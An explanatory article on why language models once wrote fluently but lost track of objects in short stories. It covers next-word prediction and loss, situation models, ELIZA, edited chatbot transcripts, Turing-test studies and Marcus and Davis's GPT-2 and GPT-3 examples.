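# Fluent dialogue and common-sense failure in language models

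## How a model can write well and lose track of an object

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to text and can write text of its own. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models. For several years the fluency of these models (their text was grammatical, idiomatic and on topic) ran well ahead of their grip on the events in a story, and on some tasks it still does. Researchers study the gap mostly with very short stories and a question, for example:

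> Nadia put her passport in the drawer. Before lunch she moved it to the suitcase.

Asked where the passport is, a weak model may reply that it is in the drawer, where it will stay safe and easy to find until the day of the trip. The reply is fluent but wrong, because the passport is in the suitcase. Such replies were common around 2020, when a question about clothes left at a dry cleaner's became a well-known example. Large models now rarely make this mistake in such short texts. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (Drożdż and Heilbron, 2026) reports that two models with about 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) scored close to perfect on slightly longer stories. The reasons for the old failure still matter because they apply whenever understanding a text depends on a detail that takes up very few of its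 words.

### Predicting the next word

Given the beginning of a text, a model assigns every word in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. (Strictly, the units are tokens, which are often pieces of words. The difference does not affect the argument.) The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its words, each taken in the light of the words before it:

P(w₁, w₂, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

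The vertical bar means "given". A product of many numbers below one soon becomes tiny, so researchers work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. The log-probability of a text is the sum of the log-probabilities of its words, and a higher value means the model assigns the text a higher probability.

In training, developers feed the model a very large body of text and adjust its parameters so that it gives higher probabilities to the words that actually came next. This reduces the loss, which is the average of −ln P over all the words, where P is the probability the model gave each one. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) describes most of modern AI as ways of harnessing a predictor built like this. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. The formula has no separate term for truth or for where an object is, so these affect the loss only as far as they help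 the model predict the next word.

The program writes by drawing a word according to the probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating. A setting called temperature, T, controls the draw. The program raises each probability to the power 1/T, then rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose that after "The passport is in the" a weak model considers only four words. The numbers are invented, and the T = 1 column shows the model's own probabilities.

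| Next word | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| drawer | 0.64 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| suitcase | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| bag | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| safe | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.16 |

As the temperature T approaches zero, the program always picks "drawer", so the model repeats its mistake. Raising T flattens the odds and makes the output vary, but it never changes the order of the odds, so "suitcase" is not the most likely word at any temperature.

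The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a critic of the whole approach, published an example of such variation in *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence* (The Gradient, 2020). He gave GPT-2, a model OpenAI had announced the year before, the same few lines about a man from Delphi, in Greece, and a woman from Venice, and let it complete a sentence about the language the man most likely speaks. It produced "Greek" on one run, "Latin" on another and "Coptic Arabic" on a third. Each completion named a language, so the sentence stayed fluent even though the answer changed. A single sampled answer, right or wrong, is therefore weak evidence about a model.

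### Base models, tuned models and written reasoning

A base model is a model trained only to predict the next word. It may continue a question with another question, as on an exam paper, instead of answering it. Developers turn a base model into an instruction-tuned model by training it further to answer requests. They use examples of good answers and reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring responses more likely. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, credits this second stage of training with teaching models to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful assistants.

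Drożdż and Heilbron compared base and tuned versions of the same models. Tuning greatly improved the models' answers to questions about where an object was, but it did not improve their results on an implicit test, which only checks whether a model gives a right continuation of the story more probability than a wrong one. So a base model that answers badly may have trouble answering questions rather than following the story.

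Written reasoning, also called chain of thought, consists of intermediate steps that a model writes before its answer. It helps because whatever the model has written becomes part of the text from which it predicts the next word. Once the model has written "the passport is now in the suitcase", it can produce the final answer mostly by copying that line. If the line is wrong, the model can copy the error into its answer just as easily.

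### What a reader keeps track of

Besides taking in its two sentences, people who follow the passport story build what psychologists call a situation model, a running record of who and what is where in the events a text describes. *Situation Models in Language Comprehension and Memory* (Zwaan and Radvansky, 1998) reports that many cognitive psychologists up to the early 1980s thought readers build and store a representation of the text itself. Two books published in 1983, one by Philip Johnson-Laird and one by Teun van Dijk and Walter Kintsch, moved the field towards representations of the situation.

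A 1972 memory experiment by John Bransford and colleagues shows why. People listened to a sentence about three turtles resting on a log while a fish swam beneath them. Many later wrongly recognised a version in which the fish swam beneath "it", the log. Other people, who heard that the turtles rested beside the log, rarely made this mistake. Both groups were tested with the same change from "them" to "it", but that change alters the scene only if the turtles are beside the log. If they are on the log, a fish beneath them is also beneath the log. The listeners had evidently stored the scene, so they often missed a change in wording that left it the same.

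Zwaan and Radvansky list five dimensions along which readers connect events: time, space, causation, motivation, and the people and objects involved. They reprint a text from Jerry Samet and Roger Schank in which two Danish fishmongers fight, one of them has a cousin in prison and a wife who lost her bathing cap, and the wife's car is double-parked. Each sentence picks up something from the one before, but together they never describe a coherent situation. Good word-to-word and sentence-to-sentence prediction could produce text like this on its own.

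Human readers do not keep perfect track of objects either. In one study described in the review, people read about a man who either put on or took off a sweatshirt before going jogging. Two sentences later, they were slower to recognise the word "sweatshirt" if he had taken it off, though the distance in the text was the same. This suggests that they tracked where the sweatshirt was, but Zwaan and Radvansky found no strong evidence that readers track space without prompting, only that they can when asked. A test that asks where things are demands more than casual reading does.

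Linguists came to a similar idea by studying small words like "a" and "it". In *Discourse Referents* (1969), Karttunen imagined a machine that reads a text to answer questions about it. The machine would need a file with a record for every person or thing in the text. "It is black" makes sense after "Bill has a car", which creates a record for the car, but not after "Bill doesn't have a car", which creates no record for "it" to refer to.

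Irene Heim turned this into a formal theory, file change semantics, in the early 1980s. Under its basic rule, as given in the course slides *Introducing dynamics* (2018), an indefinite phrase such as "a linguist" opens a new card, and a definite phrase or a pronoun adds to an old one. On this view, the meaning of a sentence is its effect on the file. *Arguing About Dynamic Meaning* (2020) quotes Heim's term for this, "file change potential", which is a function that takes one file and returns another. *Dynamic Contexts* defines a file mathematically as a set of pairs ⟨f, w⟩, where w is a way the world might be and f matches each card to an individual. For "a man owns a dog", the set holds every pair in which f(x) is a man, f(y) is a dog, and the man owns the dog in w. Each further statement removes the pairs that do not fit it.

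Suppose a story says that a box holds only a key and that someone then takes the key out. *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (Li, Nye and Andreas, 2021) uses a version with a chest. The file starts with a card for the box and a card for the key, which records that the key is in the box. The word "only" adds that nothing else is in the box. Taking out the key changes the key's card. Together, these two facts mean that the box is empty, although the word "empty" never appears. A next sentence in which someone takes an apple out of the box would be good English but would not fit the story.

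Entity tracking means keeping the locations and states of people and things up to date in this way. It requires replacing old facts as well as collecting new ones. The text explicitly says that Nadia's passport was in the drawer, but a reader has to let the second sentence override the first. A model that has only learned which words go with "passport", in this text and in the millions it was trained on, has good reason to predict "drawer".

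### One word in sixty

Why would training leave such a hole? A made-up illustration gives a sense of the sizes involved. Here is the passport story again, extended to exactly 60 words:

> Nadia put her passport in the drawer. Before lunch she moved it to the suitcase. The afternoon was warm, and she spent most of it arguing politely with the airline about a window seat. At six her brother rang and asked for the passport number, so she went back upstairs and took the passport out of the suitcase.

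Only the last word depends on where the passport is. Suppose that one model tracks the passport and gives "suitcase" a probability of 0.95 at that point, while another does not and gives it 0.25. On the other 59 words they agree exactly. The second model's extra loss is

ln(0.95 / 0.25) = ln 3.8 ≈ 1.34 nats

(a nat is the unit that comes with natural logarithms). Spread over 60 words, that is 0.022 nats per word.

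At six characters to a word, counting the space, this comes to about 0.005 bits per character. The 2020 essay *Scaling Hypothesis*, by the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen, puts the loss at which samples start to sound human, at least for a few sentences, at one to two bits per character. So the missing passport accounts for half a percent of the loss or less. The essay has a similar example with pronouns. Any reader would notice at once if a woman called Janelle were referred to as "he", but a model that picks "he" or "she" at random adds only one bit to its loss, or about 0.014 bits per character in a sentence of 73 characters.

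The answer to a story question is just the one hard word, without the 59 easy ones, so the difference between the models becomes large. The second model's loss is now 1.39 nats, compared with 0.05 for the first. Although the second model would write pages of good prose about Nadia's afternoon, it answers this question correctly only one time in four when it samples at temperature 1. If it always picks the most likely word, and "drawer" has a probability of 0.45 as in the table above, it is never right.

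An average over all words hides this kind of difference, and there is some direct evidence that what it hides matters. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) reports a method for forecasting models' performance on tasks that beat forecasts based on average loss alone, which means that the average leaves out useful information. Ability can also change a lot when the average changes only a little. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the loss of OpenAI's models on a sample of the company's own code fell by only about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, while the models improved enormously, partly through better tuning. (The match with the figure for Nadia's passport is a coincidence, and code is a different kind of text.) Since February 2026 the loss has fallen by about 0.156 a year.

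There is still strong reason to think that training could teach a model to track objects, because it covers far more than one passage. OpenAI trained its open-weight gpt-oss models on trillions of tokens of text. If just one word in ten thousand depended on where some object was, a trillion words would contain a hundred million of them. Training also does not work on the average alone, because each word contributes its own adjustment to the parameters. For the score that the model gives the correct word, the adjustment is proportional to one minus that word's probability, which is 0.75 when the probability is 0.25 and only 0.05 when it is 0.95. Some words are hard to predict whatever the model does (the afternoon in the passage could as well have been cold), and their adjustments largely cancel out over many texts. The adjustments from misplaced passports, keys and letters have something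 in common, and a model that learns to track objects reduces all of them together.

*Scaling Hypothesis* argues that a model first learns the easy regularities, such as letter frequencies, spelling and which words occur together. The remaining loss then comes increasingly from hard cases, such as whether ice cream in a freezer melts or whether a character who died ten sentences ago can speak. Eventually the model can improve only by getting these right. The essay acknowledges that this could have failed in practice, because the useful signal might have needed more text than exists, or models might have kept learning surface facts indefinitely. The argument establishes that prediction rewards keeping track of objects and characters, but only tests can show how large a model must be, and how much text it needs, before the reward takes effect.

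### Three things "understanding" may mean

If a model replies "in the suitcase", people may disagree about whether it understands the story. They often mean different things by "understand", even before they get to philosophical questions such as whether words need contact with the world to mean anything.

Keeping track of an object may simply mean answering correctly when asked where it is. This is easy to measure, but a model can easily do it by luck or by a shortcut. For example, a program that always names the last place mentioned in the text would correctly locate Nadia's passport.

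On a stricter reading, a model must answer correctly when the wording and facts change. If an added sentence says that Nadia puts her tickets in the drawer, the last-place program gives the drawer as the location of her passport. If she only thinks about moving the passport to the suitcase, the right answer changes even though few of the words do. Changes that should make no difference are just as useful. Drożdż and Heilbron replaced ordinary objects with invented words, so that a "key" became a "kel" and knowing where keys usually are no longer helped. Passing such tests rules out only the shortcuts they were designed to detect.

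Others mean that the model has an internal representation of the situation and that this representation produces its answers. Li and colleagues looked for such a representation in BART and T5. They trained simple classifiers to read facts, such as whether a container is empty, from the models' internal activations, and they also altered the activations to see whether the models' text changed accordingly. Both steps matter because a representation could be present without affecting the answer. A model could also answer well without keeping a running record. When asked about the passport, it could search back through the text for the last sentence in which the passport moved, and it would be right under every rewording that left that sentence recognisable.

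## What people infer from a convincing conversation

Most people who use a chatbot apply none of these standards. They judge how much it understands by talking to it for a while, and the faults of this method have been familiar since the 1960s.

### ELIZA

Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT wrote ELIZA, a program that held typed conversations in the manner of a psychotherapist. In *ELIZA* (1966), he explained how it worked so that readers would stop finding it magical. The program looks for a keyword in what the user types. Each keyword has templates that split the sentence into parts, and each template has patterns for building a reply. For "It seems that you hate me", one template matches "you", any words after it, and then "me". The matching pattern drops "It seems that" and puts whatever came between "you" and "me", in this case "hate", into a stock phrase, which gives "What makes you think I hate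 you".

Keywords also have ranks. "Everybody" outranks "I", so ELIZA can answer "I know everybody laughed at me" with "Who in particular are you thinking of", which sounds perceptive. The sample conversation in the paper ends with a reply that seems even more perceptive. Early on, the user mentions that a boyfriend made them come here. Much later, after some talk about a father, the user types only "Bullies", and ELIZA asks whether that has anything to do with the boyfriend making them come here. "Bullies" is not a keyword. When ELIZA finds no keyword, it prints a stock remark such as "Please go on" or returns to an earlier sentence containing "my", which is the only kind of user input it stores.

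With the script that Weizenbaum printed with the paper, "My passport is in the suitcase" can produce the reply "Is it important to you that your passport is in the suitcase", and "Where is my passport" can produce "Does that suggest anything else which belongs to you". Both replies are good English and would suit a therapist, but the second doesn't help someone find a passport.

Weizenbaum had ELIZA play a therapist because a therapist can act as if they know almost nothing about the world. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the psychiatrist replies "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes that the question has a purpose. ELIZA's users likewise credited it with knowledge and reasoning that they had supplied themselves. Weizenbaum reports that some of them were very hard to convince that ELIZA was not human, though he does not say how many. This habit of reading understanding into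 a program's replies is now called the ELIZA effect. Weizenbaum himself did not think that keeping a conversation going was enough to show understanding, and his test was whether a listener could draw valid conclusions from what it was told.

### Selected and edited conversations

Readers of a published conversation see only what an editor chose to print. In December 2019 The Economist ran an interview with GPT-2 about the year ahead and described the answers as unedited. Tom Standage, who conducted the interview, explained in a separate post that he had obtained five responses to each question and used the "most coherent, interesting or amusing" one, without changing its wording (quoted in Mind Matters' *Did the Economist Really "Interview" an AI?*, 2020). He also wrote that GPT-2 does not understand anything. Marcus concluded in The Gradient that the coherence came from the reporter, and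 called GPT-2 a perfect example of the ELIZA effect.

Selection of this kind is powerful. The weak model from the passport example answers "suitcase" one time in four, so the chance that at least one of five answers is right is

1 − 0.75⁵ ≈ 0.76

If an interviewer asked eight such questions and printed the model's first answer to each, the interview would be flawless about once in 65,000 attempts. Picking the best of five answers to each question would raise that to about once in nine attempts with the same model. To pick the right answer, the interviewer has to know where the passport is, so the printed interview shows that the interviewer can follow the story.

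The most famous conversation of this period involved more editing. Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, believed that the company's dialogue model LaMDA was sentient, and he and a collaborator interviewed it to persuade their colleagues. *Is LaMDA Sentient?* (Lemoine, 2022) describes how they made the transcript. They merged nine conversations from two days in March 2022, cut them for length and changed the order of some exchanges. They edited some of their own questions and marked those "[edited]". They did not change the wording of LaMDA's replies, but when they had prompted it to continue, they sometimes joined several replies into one. The note at the head of the version Lemoine published in June 2022 mentions the merging and the edited questions.

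The editing makes the transcript almost useless for judging whether LaMDA kept track of what it had said. One of LaMDA's replies is that it gets lonely because it sometimes goes days without talking to anyone. The next is that it has never felt loneliness as humans do, because it does not go through such days of separation. These replies appear to contradict each other, but they may come from different days, because the question between them is marked "[edited]", a label Lemoine used mostly where he had joined text from different conversations. Lemoine's questions also shaped the replies. Early on, he told LaMDA he assumed it wanted more people at Google to know it was sentient, and asked if this was true. A model trained to produce plausible continuations of a conversation is likely to agree.

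*LaMDA Comes Alive?* describes how LaMDA also used selection, rating possible replies and returning the highest-rated one. This selection is fairer than Standage's because every user benefits from it and no person has to recognise the good answer.

### Turing tests

Controlled experiments use unedited conversations and hide which replies come from a machine. Most follow a game that the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950. As *Who are you?* (2026) describes it, an interrogator exchanges messages with two hidden people, a woman and a man who pretends to be her. A machine then takes the man's place, and the game tests whether the interrogator guesses wrong as often as before. Turing's often-quoted figures of five minutes and 70% come from a separate prediction about machines around the year 2000 and were not a pass mark.

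In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen report on a three-party Turing test. The judge chats with a person and a program at the same time, as PsyPost's *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* explains, and a judge who guesses will pick the program as the human half the time. Judges picked GPT-4.5 73% of the time when it was told to adopt a humanlike persona, significantly more often than they picked the real person. LLaMa-3.1, with the same instructions, was picked 56% of the time, which was not significantly different from the rate for the people it competed with. A version of the study appeared in a journal in 2026. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* reports that the models pass as human in conversations of five or 15 minutes.

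Judges took the experiment's baselines, ELIZA and GPT-4o, for the human at similar rates, 23% and 21% of the time. GPT-4o could write working code and answer exam questions, while ELIZA could only rearrange sentences. The judges can hardly have based their choices on how much each player understood.

Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, point out that models had passed such tests only in English, with participants in the United States, and only with an elaborate persona written by researchers. They ran their own test in Finnish and predicted that the model, ChatGPT 5.2, would fail. The model wrote its own persona instructions, for a Finn between 18 and 35 who is used to typing quickly on a phone. The researchers added only that each answer should be about as long as the human's. Each of the 36 participants was both a judge and a respondent. Judges typed a question,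 saw one answer from another participant and one from the model, picked the one they thought was human, and gave a reason. They had to do this at least three times and averaged about five, in games lasting 30 to 100 minutes.

At the end, 17 judges were right, 16 were wrong and three were undecided. The researchers subtract the wrong answers from the right ones and divide by the total, which gives a score of 0.03, where zero is chance. The score is imprecise because there were so few judges. The spread they report implies a 95% confidence interval from about −0.30 to 0.36. If no judges were undecided, a score of 0.36 would mean that 68% were right. The model passes if its score does not differ significantly from zero, so a small study makes passing easier.

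The judges' reasons say more than the overall score. The two researchers sorted all 178 rounds by the main basis of the judgement:

| Basis of judgement | Rounds | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Signs of a personal self (memories, feelings, tastes) | 73 | 0.14 |
| Language (slang, grammar, typing errors) | 58 | −0.35 |
| Known abilities and limits of language models | 24 | 0.29 |
| Bodily and sensory experience of the world | 14 | 0.00 |
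| Consistency with earlier answers | 9 | −0.11 |

Judges who relied on fluency, which is what the model does best, did much worse than chance. In 23 rounds they took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human, and they were right twice and wrong 15 times because the slang usually came from the model.

None of these categories corresponds to a story question. The closest are the 14 rounds about bodily experience and the nine about consistency, which together make up 13% of the total. Rounds were sorted by the judge's reason, so one in which the judge set a puzzle but decided by the spelling of the answer would count under language. The persona instructions also allowed the model to forget details, change its view and answer evasively, so if a judge caught it losing track of something, that would have fit the persona.

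Other recent experiments also suggest that these verdicts depend on surface cues. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), human judges of spoken dialogues were right 73% of the time. A voice can reveal that a speaker is a machine without revealing what it understands. *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026) gave language models pairs of written dialogues and asked which one was between two humans. Claude Opus 4.6 chose correctly in about 78% of cases, so the text contains usable clues. Letting it reason at length before answering improved its score by less than half a percentage point, which suggests that the clues are mostly stylistic.

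### From one answer to the next

Chatbot users know that they are talking to a machine, but they need to judge whether its answers are right. Mark Steyvers and colleagues, in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), compared people's confidence in a model's answers with the model's internal confidence, and compared how well each distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Longer explanations made people more confident, even when the extra length did not make the answer more accurate. By that finding, the wordy wrong answer about Nadia's passport should convince more people than "in the drawer" alone would. People's judgements became more accurate when the researchers adjusted the explanations to reflect the model's internal confidence, so part of the problem was that the original wording did not convey it.

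People also use a model's answer to one question to judge how it will do on others. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 18,972 examples of these judgments, using questions from 79 standard test tasks. Each participant estimated how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, then saw its answer to a different question and could revise the estimate. Most randomly chosen pairs of questions did not change people's estimates, so the researchers concentrated on pairs that were likely to, and trained a small language model, BERT, to predict the changes. BERT's predictions imply that people are more likely to reconsider after seeing a wrong answer (46%) than a right one (32%). An editor who drops a model's bad answers therefore removes the evidence most likely to change readers' minds.

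One example is a test of entity tracking in which Alice, Bob and Claire start a soccer match in different positions and then trade places several times. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama-2 correctly gave Claire's final position in one such story. People who saw this became more confident that it would get a second, almost identical story right, but it got Alice's position wrong in that one. Their inference would have been sensible for a person, since anybody who can follow one series of swaps can usually follow another.

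To measure how costly such misplaced confidence is, Vafa and colleagues gave each combination of a belief and an answer a score:

y·b + α(1 − y)(1 − b)

Here *b* is a person's estimate of the chance that the model will be right, and *y* is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The weight α sets how much it matters to distrust wrong answers. They averaged the scores, using beliefs that BERT had estimated, and rescaled them to lie between zero and one. With α = 1, GPT-4 had the best score of eight models, 0.569. With α = 99, which suits a user who relies on a model only when at least 99% sure that it will be right, GPT-4 had the worst, 0.379, and a much smaller model called Alpaca had the best, 0.392.

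The reversal is striking, but the differences are tiny. At α = 99, almost the whole score comes from wrong answers, so it is roughly one minus the average chance people gave the model of getting those questions right. By that estimate, people gave GPT-4 a little over a 60% chance on questions it went on to get wrong, and they gave Alpaca about the same. So the better-supported conclusion is that people are poor at predicting where any of these models will fail. The models are now old, and the same numbers may not hold for current ones.

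### What a conversation can test

A reply is evidence of entity tracking only if a model that tracks objects is more likely to give it than a model that does not. In the passport example, a model that tracks objects answers "suitcase" with probability 0.95 and one that does not with probability 0.25, so the answer favours tracking by 3.8 to one. Both models are equally likely to say "Please go on", so that reply is not evidence either way. Ordinary conversation consists largely of such replies. If someone talks about packing for a trip, "How exciting, I hope you get some sun" is a suitable reply wherever the passport is. A model can also change the subject without arousing suspicion, because people do this all the time. If a reply is slightly off, the listener often supplies a reason for it, as the patient who mentioned the boat did.

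A good reply to all this is that it counts only against easy conversations. Segersven and Henttonen think the usual complaint about mimicry understates how much competence fluent interaction takes. They cite an earlier test among rock climbers, in which a model got the slang and the facts right but could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. Judges who know what to ask can evidently learn more than judges who make small talk. In the Finnish test, too, judges who relied on the known strengths and weaknesses of language models did best, though with only 24 rounds their advantage fell just short of statistical significance.

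A lack of understanding is harder to hide in a conversation with a practical purpose. Weizenbaum (1967), in *Contextual Understanding by Computers*, argued that the purpose of a conversation determines how much understanding is adequate. The response "Does that suggest anything else which belongs to you" may be adequate in therapy, but not for a traveller with a taxi waiting.

Extra time helps only if the judge uses it. The Finnish games lasted at least half an hour but contained only about five questions each, and Jones and Bergen's models could pass for human for 15 minutes. Five questions like the one about the passport would take a couple of minutes. If a model answered all five correctly, and no shortcut would produce all five answers, the odds in favour of tracking would be 3.8⁵, or nearly 800 to one. Marcus was trying such questions on GPT-2 by October 2019, two months before The Economist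 printed its interview.

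## Hand-written stories put to GPT-2 and GPT-3

Marcus wrote his own questions, each a sentence or two long, typed them into websites that ran GPT-2, and published the output. Anyone could do the same, and many people did. Until about 2022, much of the public argument over whether language models understand anything relied on a few dozen very short stories like his.

### Trophies, keys and dry cleaning

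GPT-2 was a base model, so Marcus usually left the last sentence of a story unfinished for it to complete. For two trophies on a table plus one more, GPT-2 gave the total as five. For four plates with one cookie on each, it gave 24. In *Gaslighting and reality in AI*, Marcus recalls Yann LeCun, chief AI scientist at Facebook, replying that this was only about maths, which nobody had trained the model to do. But another example involved no arithmetic. A narrator leaves some keys at a booth in the back of a pub and goes home, and GPT-2's completion put the keys on an old genie in a little tower in England.

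Marcus's essay in The Gradient also reported that GPT-2 scored about 20.6% on a pilot benchmark he had presented in December 2019. The essay doesn't describe the questions or the scoring, so the number is hard to interpret. Its list of things GPT-2 did well is more useful. The model usually stayed on topic and kept to the characters it was given, so a passage about Chris and Terry would probably continue with Chris and Terry. In terms of Karttunen's file, GPT-2 kept the characters' records but got the facts in them wrong.

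The dry-cleaner question appeared in print the next month, in *The Next Decade in AI* (Marcus, 2020). The narrator dropped some clothes off at the dry cleaner's the day before, has yet to pick them up, and asks, "Where are my clothes?" GPT-2 continues "at my mom's house". In a companion example, six frogs sit on a log, two leave and three join, and GPT-2 gives the new total as seventeen. GPT-2 answered the first question with a place and the second with a number, as each required, but both answers were wrong.

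Marcus concluded from this that GPT-2 has no internal model of the world. He argued that a system needs such a model, and a way of updating it, to know where the clothes are. Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI had told The New Yorker that a machine able to predict the next word perfectly would have the equivalent of understanding. Marcus replied that comprehension means interpreting what has happened, and that predicting "a number comes next" is a different and much easier task. His account describes GPT-2's mistakes well but doesn't establish their cause, because a model with no record of the scene and a model with a poor one could both put the clothes at mom's house.

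### 157 runs on GPT-3

In May 2020, OpenAI described GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, over a hundred times as many as GPT-2. Marcus and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, asked for access and didn't get it, so a colleague, Douglas Summers-Stay, ran their stories for them. That August, MIT Technology Review's *GPT-3, Bloviator* included six of the failures. GPT-3 continued the dry-cleaner question with "I have a lot of clothes."

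Marcus and Davis also published every run, which few people in this debate did. Their *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning* (2020) lists 157 runs of about 80 stories, which they marked as 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed responses. They ran most stories twice, once at temperature zero and once with settings that Summers-Stay preferred: a temperature of 0.7, a cut-off that removes unlikely words, and a penalty for repetition.

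GPT-3 got a little under half of the questions right, but that doesn't show how often it would get such questions right in general. The authors rightly call their totals "essentially meaningless". They wrote the stories to be difficult. They also tried each one first on AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that ran on a version of GPT-3, and dropped it if the game gave a reasonable answer. They didn't count the stories they dropped, and the number can't be worked out from their log.

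Individual runs can still be informative, especially the ten under the heading "Tracking individuals", which cover six stories. Five of those runs failed, including GPT-3's only run on the dry-cleaner question, which was at temperature zero.

In another story, seven people whose names run from Amy to George go to a party. Betty and Charlie get bored, and Ezra and Flip go out to get beer. In both runs, GPT-3 completed the sentence "The only people left are" with "Amy and David", omitting George. The story is slightly ambiguous because it says that Betty and Charlie get bored but not that they leave. Five people are left if they stayed and three if they went, so GPT-3's answer is wrong either way.

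The last two failures are more debatable. Peter invites Mary, Sid and Imogene to dinner at his house. Sid and Imogene, both nurses, arrive promptly at eight, wait fifteen minutes and get a phone call. GPT-3 made Peter the caller both times, once stuck in traffic with Mary and once just running late. Marcus and Davis object that Peter is presumably at home, so the call should come from Mary. They are probably right, but hosts are sometimes late for their own dinners, and the fifteen-minute wait would make sense if the two nurses were stuck outside.

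GPT-3 got the other three stories right every time. At a restaurant where only Jack had ordered fish, it had Jack answer the question about the fish. When a narrator put away the scissors and the pencil, it identified the pen and the eraser as the items still on the desk. In the hardest of the three, four sailors called John, Mary, Elizabeth and Susan walk into a bar. Mary and Elizabeth talk at length about seashells, dragons and two fictional characters named Prince Arthur and Lord Dazzle, then leave. GPT-3 identified the two remaining sailors as John and Susan, and did not count Prince Arthur among the people in the bar.

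Finding George and finding John both require removing the people who left from the list of people who came. GPT-3 did this correctly in the bar story but not in the party story. The bar story has four names, while the party story has seven. The bar story also mentions that two sailors remain, and it gives both departures in one plain sentence. Any of these differences could be the reason, and we can't tell which from six stories written one at a time.

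### Continuing a text or answering a question

Some readers of the log thought the tests were unfair because GPT-3 was a base model and the prompts didn't say that they were test questions. Someone who has just mentioned leaving clothes at the dry cleaner's has no need to ask where they are. If such a passage appeared in a novel or on a web page, the same person could easily go on musing, and "I have a lot of clothes" would be a plausible next sentence. Summers-Stay compared GPT-3 to an improv actor who never breaks character and doesn't care whether an answer is right.

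The objection is good, but it doesn't apply to every failure. For each one, we can check whether a careful writer who had followed the story might have written the same continuation. If so, the continuation is little or no evidence that the model lost track of the story.

By this standard the dry-cleaner answer, the best-known example of the period, shows almost nothing about GPT-3. GPT-2's answer, "At my mom's house," is harder to excuse because it names a place for the clothes and the place is wrong. GPT-3's response to a story about a lawyer shows just as little. The lawyer's suit is stained but a stylish French bathing suit is clean, and GPT-3 sent the lawyer to court in the bathing suit. A writer who brings up the bathing suit at such length is plainly going to use it. In another story, the narrator absent-mindedly pours grape juice into cranberry juice, can't smell anything because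 of a cold, and drinks it. GPT-3 continued "You are now dead." Grape juice is harmless, but every other detail fits a story about poison.

The George example is different because "The only people left are" has to end in a list of people, in a novel as much as in an exam, and no careful writer would leave him out. GPT-2's seventeen frogs would also be wrong in either kind of text, as would a run in the log where a narrator with 15 trophies sells five, adds one and still has 15.

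The clearest example is a pair of runs about a china plate. The plate is eight inches across, and the narrator wants to mail it but has only one box. The box measures five by five by two inches in one version and twelve by twelve by four in the other. At temperature zero, GPT-3 continued both with the same sentence: you will have to pack the plate in a box that is too small. Marcus and Davis marked the first as a failure and the second as a success, presumably because the second goes on to recommend packing material for the empty space. But the size of the box made no difference to what GPT-3 wrote about whether the plate would fit. The style of the story may explain the sentence, since "The only box you have" suggests a problem, but a twelve-inch box is still not too small for an eight-inch plate. The two versions form a minimal pair, which is two versions of a question that differ in one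 small fact that reverses the right answer, though this seems to have gone unnoticed.

Gwern Branwen, who wrote *Scaling Hypothesis*, took the objection further in a tweet quoted in *The GPT-3 in Your MFA* (2020): "Sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence." When GPT-3 seemed to fail, he nearly always found a prompt and settings that worked, and he concluded that the failure had been his. Marcus and Davis accepted that this often happens. They had themselves got GPT-3 to answer the grape juice question correctly by stating that some mixtures are dangerous and others are fine, then offering a choice between the two. But they complained that nobody can know in advance which wording will work.

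The second half of Branwen's rule is sound, but the first half needs a limit. Flipping a coin would give the right answer to the two-option version of the grape juice question half the time. And a person who keeps rewording a question until the model gets it right has to know the answer already, much like the reporter who chose among GPT-2's replies for The Economist. A success is better evidence of knowledge when the wording was fixed beforehand and the answer was hard to guess.

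### The repaired examples

In June 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander gave a newer version of GPT-3 prompts that earlier versions of GPT had failed. *My Bet* (Alexander, 2022) describes a cycle in which a company releases a model, Marcus finds trivial tasks that it fails, and a bigger model then does those tasks easily. Of nine GPT-2 failures, the newer GPT-3 got between five and seven right, depending on how strict the marking was. Of the six GPT-3 failures in MIT Technology Review, it got four right, including the dry-cleaner question, which it answered with "Your clothes are at the dry cleaner's." Alexander gave half credit for the lawyer, who still wore the bathing suit but now knew it was a bad idea.

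The new model still got the keys in the pub wrong, placing them in the narrator's purse. Alexander blamed the wording, because people who write "My keys are now" usually mean that the keys have moved. When he asked a plain question about someone who leaves their keys on a table in a bar and goes home, the model correctly answered that they were still on the table. This supports the continuation objection, though the new version was also shorter and left out the army base and the old mill town.

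The bet in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* (Alexander, 2025) was about images. A commenter called Vitor doubted that image generators would soon learn to put the right objects in the right places, and Alexander bet $100 that they would by June 2025. Alexander reports winning that month with images from ChatGPT 4o. The result supports the general view that such errors go away, but it did not settle whether they do in stories.

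Alexander tried a similar question alongside each original to check whether OpenAI had simply taught the model the published answers, and found no sign that it had. *Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3* (2022) had raised that suspicion a few months earlier, after a question that used to produce rambling replies began to produce the same sensible one every time.

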